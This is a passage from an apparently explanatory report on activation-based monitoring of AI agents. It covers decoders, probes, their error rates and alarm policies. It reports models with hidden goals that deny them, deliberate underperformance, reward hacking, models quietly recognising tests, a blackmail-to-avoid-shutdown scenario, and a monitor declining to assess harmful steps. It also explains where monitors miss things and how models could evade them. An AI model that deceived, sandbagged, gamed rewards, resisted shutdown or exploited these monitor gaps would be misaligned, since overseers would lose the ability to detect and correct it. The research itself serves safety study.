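A list of active features does not show how the concepts are related. A sentence could state whether the shop's agent is sending passwords out or checking that nobody can send them out, so researchers have looked for ways to translate activations into words.

### The logit lens

The simplest method needs no training. The logit lens applies a model's output layer, which normally scores the next token from the final vector, to an earlier activation *x*, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the formula:

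list = the *k* tokens with the highest scores in *W* · norm(*x*)

Here norm is the usual rescaling before the output layer, and *W* has one row of numbers for each token. Suppose the rescaled activation after layer 20 is (2, 1), and the rows for "send", "save" and "cat" are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0). The scores are 3, 1 and −2, so "send" ranks highest with 12 layers remaining.

The list contains only single tokens, so it cannot show what the agent would send or to whom. Earlier layers may also hold information in a form that the output layer cannot use. A refinement called the tuned lens learns a separate conversion for each layer.

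### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by lightly retraining a copy of the monitored model. A reviewer could ask the oracle, "Is the agent about to send data to an outside server?"

The question contains a placeholder token. After the oracle's second layer, software adds the captured activation *x* to the placeholder's vector *r*:

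new *r* = *r* + |*r*| × *x* / |*x*|

The bars stand for a vector's length. If *r* has length 10 and *x* has length 50, the software divides *x* by 5 before adding it. The oracle then generates its answer as usual.

Training an activation oracle requires questions with known answers. The forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* counts about a million training examples, of which 600,000 ask for the words before or after a position in ordinary text. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* notes that nobody has to label these, because the answers are already in the text. According to a summary from the research programme MATS, on all four main tests the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that use a model's internals, and on three they beat every other method.

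Activation oracles did less well on new safety tasks. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports vague answers, made-up details stated with confidence, and text inversion, in which an oracle recovers the input text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. For example, from the activation at "server", an oracle might infer that the user wrote something about sending passwords elsewhere, and judge the request from those words. The answer would be right, but a monitor that reads only the text could have given it too.

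Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix this with better questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. With this and other changes, such as using five neighbouring layers, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores 0. They still call the gains in capability marginal.

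They also found that some poor results came from a badly placed threshold. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle nearly always answered "No" and was right half the time, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. On narrow tasks, even oracles with extra training for the task did not beat simple linear probes.

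### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle helps only if the reviewer knows what to ask. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic presented the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation without needing a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares it to a sparse autoencoder with ordinary English in place of the learned dictionary.

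An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the monitored model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and writes a description of four or five short passages. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the capture point. It receives the description, without the activation, and turns it back into a vector. Training tries to minimise the distance between the original activation *x* and the reconstruction *x̂*, after scaling both to length 1:

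error = |*x* − *x̂*|²

Suppose *x* is (0.6, 0.8). A description that leads the reconstructor to (0.8, 0.6) has an error of 0.08, while one that leads to (1, 0) has an error of 0.8. Each training step works as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each one into a vector, and the reward for each description is its error with a minus sign.
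3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like those that earned the most.
4. Ordinary supervised training moves the reconstructor's answers closer to the true activation.

The reward does not require readable English, and in early experiments some runs drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to this starting point. The summaries may also pass on Opus's assumptions about how models think.

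Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which compares an NLA's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.4, an NLA with an error of 0.08 scores 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8. Their NLAs started at 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions also became more informative. In five tests on three Claude models, a grader tried to infer known facts from the descriptions alone, and its results improved over training. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on classification questions about Opus 4.6's activations. A language model with the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests don't show what NLAs reveal beyond the transcript.

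Editing a description can change what the model does. Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activation included this plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model switched to a "mouse" or "house" rhyme in about half the attempts, so the description had captured something that affected the output.

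### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. In one such case, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the auditors to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

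The auditors also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined without mentioning a test, but an NLA description contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

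Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports flagging rates of 16% for a test of destructive coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

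Nobody can directly observe whether a model recognises a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the rate changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model's activations towards test awareness and fell when they steered away from it. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several of these differences could be due to chance.

The percentages are useful only for comparison, since decoding more tokens would give more chances of a flag. In the blackmail test, awareness appeared less often in the NLA's output than in the model's own writing, because most of the 50 decoded tokens came from other parts of a long response.

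### An auditing game

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs could uncover a motive that researchers had planted in a model. The researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because its training documents said reward models gave such recipes higher scores. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of these behaviors.

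| Auditor's access to training data | Result without an NLA | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success in under 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools | Success in 12% to 15% |
| All stages | Some success through search | Higher success rate |
| First stage only, which contained the planted documents | Search worked well | No benefit |

Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these settings. Both tools were trained on general text that did not include the planted documents, but the NLA began as a copy of the audited model and so started with its knowledge. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from NLAs at a later layer mentioned particular habits but not their common cause. Even the setup that succeeded without training data failed at least 85% of the time.

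Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked more directly for what training had added. They subtracted an original model's activations from those of a version trained to hide a secret word, then used an NLA to describe the difference. This recovered the word for most of the models they tested.

### Invented details

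NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, plausible details that are false. One description of the rabbit poem included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually fit the theme of the text. For example, a description of a text on Korean history included a real historical source that the text did not mention.

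In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model check every claim in descriptions from Anthropic's four released NLAs for open models. The original text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. Yet a judge given only the descriptions picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

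Training rewards any words that help the reconstructor, so a description can be useful even if it is mostly wrong. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly identified the topic as someone's real name, but it included three wrong names. In the shop's case, a description might correctly mention leaked customer data but misstate which data leaked or where it went.

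These error rates may somewhat overstate how often claims about the model itself are wrong. A correct statement about an unwritten plan would count as unsupported because the text doesn't contain the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the confabulation rate in Claude stayed roughly constant as reconstruction improved, but it rose when Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models.

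### Two codes with the same score

Denamganaï proved in October 2026 that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader learns the truth from the text. Imagine two NLAs for the shop's agent, each with its own private code:

| What the agent is about to do | First NLA's description | Second NLA's description | Vector that both reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send passwords away | "sending passwords away" | "fixing a typo" | (0.6, 0.8) |
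| Fix a typo | "fixing a typo" | "sending passwords away" | (0.8, −0.6) |

The second verbalizer swaps the two phrases, and its reconstructor swaps them back. Both NLAs return the same vectors and get the same score, but a reviewer who trusts the second will be wrong every time. The proof extends this to any reversible change of wording *s*. If *V* is the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor, then:

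*R* after undoing *s*, after *s*, after *V* = *R* after *V*

The change cancels out before the score is computed, so the score cannot detect it.

Real NLAs don't necessarily use such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. But an NLA can score well even when its descriptions are poor. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who began one NLA's training with implausible descriptions. That NLA explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

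### Testing what a reader learns

Denamganaï then tested directly whether descriptions help a reader tell true statements from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true statements and up to eight rivals for each, with one or two details changed. Another model had to find the true one using a single kind of evidence. The score is the share of rivals that rank below the true statement. Because the wording alone might give the answer away, Denamganaï also measured a floor, the score with evidence from the wrong conversation:

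gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With NLA descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, the judge scored 0.615 and the floor was 0.563, a gain of 12%.

| Evidence | Gain |
|---|---|
| Transcript | Nearly 100% |
| NLA description, Gemma-3-12B | 26% |
| Activation oracle, Gemma-3-12B | 19% |
| NLA description, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% |
| Logit lens, either model | At most 7% |

The judge did much better when the rival statements came from other conversations, so the descriptions conveyed the subject but few of the details. The transcript was bound to do best on this test because it determined which statement was true. The oracle was also at a disadvantage because its only prompt was "Describe this text", with no question about the details.

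In a second test, the models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, and sometimes the model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. The transcript could not show which, so Denamganaï also ran each question without the hint.

A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could partly tell these cases apart, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma. None of the 1,095 NLA descriptions of activations at that point mentioned a hint, and judges that used them gained at most 8%. Denamganaï did not decode activations at other tokens, and those descriptions might have mentioned the hint.

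### Checks against confabulation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes instead of trusting single claims. They also recommend giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because those claims are more often true. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

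For oracles, Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight responses agree. On a task of finding a model's secret word, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but kept only 19.4% of the items. Out of 100 secret words, an investigator would get about 19 answers, 18 of them correct, and lose nearly 30 correct answers that asking once would have given. The filter also doesn't remove mistakes that the oracle makes consistently.

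Lek and colleagues changed the training reward instead. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out half the options, but the average of left and right is still zero, so the description doesn't improve the reconstructor's single best guess and gets no extra reward under the old scheme. Their Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" lets the reconstructor conclude that the activation points right.

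On Gemma-3-12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, still a majority, while usefulness stayed about the same.

### Training a model to report on itself

Another approach is to train the monitored model to answer questions about its own behavior. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the usual user and assistant roles. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can access the assistant's computation, so it needs no hook. Its exchanges stay out of the assistant's context.

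The researchers trained the observer on questions whose answers they could check. For some, the observer had to predict how the assistant would respond to a request. For others, the researchers told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the resulting behaviour without seeing the instruction. Further training kept the assistant's answers close to the original model's.

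They tested it on new tasks, including detecting lies, sycophancy and cheating on coding tests:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| Separate text monitor | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |

Two larger models trained on the same questions scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that access to the assistant's computation helps. But both did worse than the separate text monitor, which had no such training, so something else may have held them back. The observer's lead over the text monitor also disappeared when both reasoned before answering, with the observer scoring 0.823 and the text monitor 0.822.

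The study covers one model, with its written reasoning switched off. It includes no models with hidden goals, which matters because the observer and the assistant share weights, so a harmful goal in one might affect the other. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, which could learn to evade them.

### The cost of a description

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, using a model about as large as the monitored one. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, decoding the shop's 60,000-token session would cost:

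| Activations decoded | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 60,000 | 30 million | $300 |
| 50 at random | 25,000 | $0.25 |
| 10 around an alarm | 5,000 | $0.05 |

For a model the size of Beam, one description would take about 23 trillion operations, over 30 million times as many as the Iris probe needs to score a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to decode every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An oracle that answers only "Yes" or "No" takes less computation, but still has to run a language model for every question.

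Decoding a random sample of tokens takes little compute, but works only for signs that appear throughout a session. If the request for passwords takes up 20 tokens, 50 random picks have less than a 2% chance of hitting any of them. A monitor that uses less compute than the decoder therefore has to choose which tokens to decode. If a probe raised an alarm at "server", a reviewer could decode the ten tokens around it, look for recurring themes and compare them with the transcript. Decoders also suit audits before release and investigations after an incident, when people have time to confirm a finding by other means. Probes are better for automatically deciding whether to stop an agent, because they can score every token and an operator can measure their error rates in advance.

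## What internal states reveal that the transcript does not

A probe that detects a harmful request may only be picking up what is plain in the transcript. In the shop example, a text monitor could also catch the request for the password function. The case for hooks therefore depends on how much more a monitor can detect with activations than with the full text alone.

### Lower cost and new information

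Activations can reveal something that the text doesn't show, or they can make it possible to detect what the text does show with less compute. The probes for Gemini and Beam already demonstrate this saving. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found that copying one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model did not measurably delay a single request and delayed eight simultaneous requests by 0.067%. A probe may be worth running for the saving alone, even if a large text monitor would catch everything that the probe does.

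New information is harder to demonstrate, and Gao gives a short argument that in one sense there is none. Let *O* be all the text the model has processed so far, *A* an activation, and *Y* whether the model will do harm. The weights are fixed, so the text completely determines the activation: *A* = *f*(*O*). Any rule *h*(*A*) that uses the activation is therefore the same as a rule *h*(*f*(*O*)) that uses only the text. In the notation of information theory:

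*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0

This means that someone who already knows *O* learns nothing more about *Y* from *A*.

The argument applies to an observer who could carry out the model's whole computation. Real text monitors can do much less. They may receive only part of the text, and the watched model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down. They also don't have the watched model's weights, and two models can write the same sentence for different reasons. Even with the whole text, a monitor may miss a clue that the watched model has already picked out. Researchers need experiments to find out how much these gaps matter in practice.

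### Reading a replay instead of the original run

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested what a monitor loses when it reads an altered copy of a conversation. They gave four models stories from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model answered A for yes or B for no, without writing any reasoning. The user gave an opinion in one run but not in the other.

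Oldfield and colleagues kept the cases in which the model agreed with the user. The monitor had to determine whether the model would have answered differently without the user's opinion. The transcript doesn't show this, because a model that agrees with the user might have given the same answer anyway.

Each monitor was a copy of the watched model with a small set of extra trained weights (a LoRA adapter). These weights switched on only after the answer, so the monitor could use the stored results of the whole conversation without changing it. To test whether monitors could detect purely internal information, the researchers added a fixed random vector to one activation, with either a plus or a minus sign. The monitors learned to identify the sign, which was unrelated to the text.

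They then trained separate monitors on the original conversations and on three altered versions. Every monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run.

| What the method uses | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same conversation after a notice that it is a replay | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same words, packed into a single message | 0.95–0.97 |
| Story reworded by another AI model | 0.87–0.91 |
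| The original run's probabilities for the two answers | 0.92–0.96 |
| Asking the model itself, without training | 0.64–0.80 |

The original version beat the strongest altered one by at most 0.014, and on one of the four models the lead was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment shows that a monitor can do nearly as well without the exact computation that produced the answer. It doesn't compare activations with text, because all the altered versions still involve activations.

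Even the "original" activations came from rerunning the exact saved tokens through the model. Monitors trained on live activations did almost as well, so rerunning a transcript loses little compared with saving its activations.

The row for answer probabilities needs only the model's output scores:

margin = ln *p*(other answer) − ln *p*(chosen answer)

The margin is −0.2 if the model gave its answer a probability of 55%, and −4.6 if it gave 99%. The transcript shows the same letter in both cases, but the user's opinion is much more likely to have changed the answer in the first case. A monitor can therefore get much of what the transcript leaves out from the model's output probabilities, without reading its middle layers.

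The original activations helped more in the 13% to 17% of test cases where rewording the story changed the answer the model gave without a hint. Every method did worse on these cases than on the rest, and the AUROC of the margin was up to 0.275 lower. Monitors trained on the original run did best on all four models, often by a wider gap. The model's opinion was probably unstable in these cases, so a run in a slightly different context was a poorer guide to what had happened in the original run.

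In a second task, an agent accepted or rejected proposed code changes. The agent received a planted note claiming that a human had already approved the change, and the monitor had to tell whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note. The original version scored 0.94 on one model and 0.80 on another, about 0.01 above the best altered version on each. On the second model, the margin alone scored 0.82.

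In both tasks the model answered with a single letter. The small lead may not carry over to long agent sessions, where the transcript can contain more evidence of what the model is doing, but a text monitor also has more to overlook.

### Direct comparisons with text

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked whether tools that read activations help explain a model's behaviour. They first collected surprising behaviours and tested the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

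Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted from the transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions for either watched model. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions explicitly identified the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

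Similar tools had done better in auditing games, such as the one where a model added chocolate to recipes. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted motive appears in the activations but not in the prompt, while the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already. They also re-examined four case studies published with the NLA, including the replies in Russian and the planned rhyme. Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A guess still needs confirming, but this weakens the best published examples of decoders producing explanations nobody would have thought of.

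*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with two earlier decoders. One test asked for facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 when given only the text and the question, the same as the better decoder. With Ministral 8B, the text-only method scored 0.68 and the decoder 0.61. When the decoder had learned facts that the watched model hadn't, it often used those facts in its answers. In the shop's case, such a decoder might report that the agent recognises an attack when only the decoder does.

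These results are stronger evidence against decoders than against activations. In Denamganaï's test with a professor's hint, a linear probe did better than the decoders, and the judge did slightly worse with the activation oracle's descriptions than with descriptions of an unrelated conversation.

Gao directly compared simple probes with text monitors. The table gives each monitor's recall at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%.

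| What the monitor predicts | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a conversation is high-stakes | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Whether an agent will follow a planted instruction | 5% | 5% | 3% |

Activations helped in the first two tasks but not in the third. The largest gain was over the weakest text monitor, which used only the words in the conversation. In the other two tasks, the text monitor also had forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe, by contrast, found fewer high-stakes conversations than a full language model did.

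Activations can look more informative than they are when they are compared with a weak text baseline. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), detectors trained on activations easily beat a text detector at predicting when an AI judge would mark an answer down unfairly. But the text detector was GPT-4o mini, a small model that wasn't trained for the task. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter test, with the same stories, cut-off point and training procedure for both text and activations. Even if activations do better under these conditions, the result applies only to the text methods tested, since a better method might find the same information in the text.

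### Probes for sabotage

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report one of the strongest results for probes compared with capable text monitors. They trained probes to detect statements that a model has reason to believe are false, using 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain such a statement. These statements contradict either something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the labels don't depend on which model is being monitored.

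To check an agent, software adds a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" to a side copy of the session after each step. It fills in the answer "No" and uses a probe to score the activations, then does the same with "Yes". The step's score is the "No" score minus the "Yes" score. If the probe gives 0.9 to "No" and 0.2 to "Yes", the step scores 0.7. The subtraction removes the effect of anything in the session that raises both scores equally.

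The researchers tested this in SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two simulated workplaces where an agent has an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden harmful one as well. The best probe on Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. In BashArena the AUROCs were even closer, but the recall was not:

| Monitor for Qwen3.5-397B in BashArena | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
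|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.980 | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.976 | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-397B monitoring its own transcript | 0.957 | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.937 | No usable threshold |

GPT-6.1 Sol gave so many harmless steps the highest possible score that no threshold could keep its false alarms down to 1%. The thresholds were set using the same steps used to measure the results, which inflates the measured performance of every monitor, including the probe.

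The text monitors also had less information, because they received neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, the opening instructions that told it to carry out the hidden task. Those instructions were in the agent's context, so its activations could reflect them. This is the first gap in Gao's argument, missing text, and an operator with the full transcript could close it by giving the text monitor all of it. A model that developed a harmful aim by itself would have no such instruction in its context, and it isn't clear how much of the probes' advantage would remain.

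Refusals also handicapped some text monitors. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to assess about half of Qwen3.5-397B's harmful steps in SHADE-Arena, mostly because its safety filter treated them as cyber content. GPT-6.1 Sol, another text monitor, flagged 65.1% of Kimi K3's harmful steps in SHADE-Arena at a 1% false positive rate, slightly more than the best probe's 64.5%.

The probes did much worse on small models. On the smallest Nemotron-3 model, the best probe flagged 23% of the harmful steps in SHADE-Arena. On the three largest models, results kept improving with more training data, up to the full set. The study is at least strong evidence that probes can lower the cost of monitoring, because a small probe performed about as well as monitors that are themselves large language models.

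### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested cases where the transcript cannot contain the answer. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it when asked. One version makes up citations when answering questions about AI safety.

Suppose the researchers ask this version and another one whether they have the goal of making up citations. Both say no, but only the first is lying. A text monitor given only this exchange can't tell which one is lying, because the difference is in the models' weights. In a similar test with the written reasoning removed, a probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Gao's argument still holds, since it concerns a single model with known weights, but a real text monitor doesn't have access to the weights.

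Some hidden goals were harder to detect. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight versions, just over 0.8 for two more, and 0.63 for the last, which was trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. That last figure rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour, which the researchers take as a sign that the model hadn't believed it had the goal before then.

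A much simpler method did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight versions against the probe's 0.908. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to admitting and to denying a lie when asked whether it answered truthfully. As with the margin in Oldfield and colleagues' experiment, the information was missing from the transcript, but a hook on the output scores could have captured most of it.

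In another test, Chinese models answered 90 politically sensitive questions, sometimes repeating false official positions. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers from their text alone, so a text monitor with the right knowledge could detect these lies. The probes would be useful here if every available text monitor shared the watched model's false beliefs.

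### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire announced in September 2026 that it had found an internal signal for reward hacking. It started from simple made-up examples of code and computed a direction:

direction = average activation in cheating examples − average activation in honest examples

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). A new activation of (4, 5) scores 2 × 4 + 0 × 5 = 8, and an activation of (1, 5) scores 2.

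To find out what the direction stood for, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that scored highest on it. One describes computer makers who design machines to be fast only during speed tests. Another describes a program that hid information in images to get around its task. The direction seems to be related to cheating, but both texts describe someone else's cheating. A signal like this might therefore also rise when an honest agent reads about cheating or repairs a test that others have exploited.

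Goodfire reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models on three common agent benchmarks. Its examples range from copying a remembered solution to thinking about hidden tests or recognising an evaluation. A model can recognise an evaluation and still do the work honestly, so these rates depend heavily on which behaviours count as reward hacking.

The labels matter even more for Goodfire's claim that its probes catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss. To count such a case, someone has to show without using the probe that the model cheated. If another language model found the cheating by reading the same transcript, the evidence was in the text and the first monitor missed it. A label from outside the transcript, such as a rerun with the loophole closed, would be better evidence that the activations held information the transcript lacked. Goodfire also sells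 interpretability software, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The hidden-goal experiment is stronger evidence that activations can hold such information, because the researchers knew from each model's training which goal it had.

### Signals that the model may not use

A probe can predict a behaviour from a number that plays no part in causing it. Suppose two numbers in the shop agent's activations matter. One drives the decision to send data out, and the other only records that the conversation is about passwords. In the training examples they always rise together:

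| Situation | Decision number | Password number | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful training example | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Harmless training example | 0 | 0 | No |
| New case: harmless lesson on passwords | 0 | 4 | No |
| New case: theft of payment records | 4 | 0 | Yes |

A probe that uses only the password number, with a threshold of 2, classifies every training example correctly but gets both new cases wrong. More training examples of the same kind wouldn't expose the mistake. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to prevent such shortcuts by balancing their data for transcript length and message count.

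A large probe can also learn patterns that the watched model never represented. Researchers can test for this with a control task, in which they give each word a random label, such as 0 or 1, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe reaches 95% accuracy on the real property and 90% on the random labels, most of its success may come from memorisation. If it reaches only 55% on the random labels, the activations probably represent the property in an accessible form. The test matters more for large probes, such as Hollinsworth and colleagues' largest, which has about 7 million parameters, than for linear ones.

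A control task cannot show whether the model uses the information a probe detects. To test that, researchers have to change the activation and let the model continue. In the example, raising the password number from 0 to 4 would change the probe's score but not the agent's behaviour. Raising the decision number would make the agent send the data. The experiment that turned a planned rabbit into a mouse used this method.

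*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses interventions to find the internal representations through which a change affects what a model writes. Its experiments showed that reconstructing activations more accurately does not necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour better. A sparse autoencoder or NLA could therefore capture most of an activation and still lose the small part that determines the next action.

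Interventions can also mislead, because a large change may push an activation to values that never occur in normal use. A monitor can use a measurement that only correlates with harmful behaviour, as long as the correlation holds, which an operator can check on new data. Knowing the cause matters more for steering and for judging whether a probe will still work in untested situations.

### What a silent monitor shows

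When a monitor raises no alarm, the chance of harm falls by an amount that depends on its error rates:

odds of harm after silence = odds before × (1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate)

In the earlier example with 10,000 coding sessions, the stricter threshold leaves 9,821 without an alarm, 20 of them harmful. A session without an alarm therefore has a 0.2% chance of being harmful, compared with 1% for all sessions. This is useful, but it doesn't prove that any single session is harmless.

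If a monitor's threshold is badly set, the absence of an alarm can be uninformative. Gao used probes to predict whether an agent that had just received a planted instruction would obey it. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. At the threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. It also raised no false alarms, so the fraction in the formula is 1 and the absence of an alarm leaves the odds unchanged. A few harmless attempts with extreme scores can push the threshold above the scores of all the harmful ones while hardly affecting the AUROC.

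Recall also applies only to the kind of harm tested. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes are meant to detect statements that the model believes to be false. If the shop's user convinced the agent that the password function was part of an approved security audit, the agent could describe its work honestly while sending the passwords to a thief. The probe might not flag this, though the harm would be the same. Detection may also weaken if a model is trained against a monitor or acts to avoid it, which is one reason *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) rejects low scores as proof of safety.

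When a monitor flags nothing, that result applies only to the conversation it checked. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of their eight models to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free users, it behaved like the original model. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users, in which case the probe was right not to flag those denials. But an auditor who tested only free accounts would have found almost no evidence that the same model promotes Bird Labs to business customers and denies it.

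## From scores to alarms

A probe can score every token in the online shop's 60,000-token session, but the system has to turn those scores into a single decision about whether to interrupt the agent. This requires a rule for combining the scores, a threshold, and often a second monitor that checks the alarms.

### What counts as one case

The simplest rule raises an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, write it for a safety score *s*, where low values mean danger:

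alarm by step *t* if *s*ₖ < λ at any step *k* up to *t*

Here λ is the threshold, and a step can be a token, a step of reasoning or a whole reply. A harmless sequence counts as at most one false alarm, however many of its steps cross the threshold. *SentGuard* (2026) presents a text monitor that checks an answer after every sentence, and it counts false alarms the same way. This method suits any monitor that can stop an answer, since one false alarm is enough to interrupt the user.

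Every step is another chance for a false alarm. If a harmless session has *n* steps, and each independently raises a false alarm with probability *p*, then:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Gao calculates that a 5% error rate per step grows to 40% over 10 steps and 64% over 20. The next table gives the error rate that would keep the shop's false alarms to 1% of harmless sessions, assuming chunks of 100 tokens and 40 turns.

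| Unit that the monitor judges | Judgements per session | Highest tolerable false alarm rate per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 60,000 | 1 in 6 million |
| Chunk | 600 | 1 in 60,000 |
| Turn | 40 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Session | 1 | 1 in 100 |

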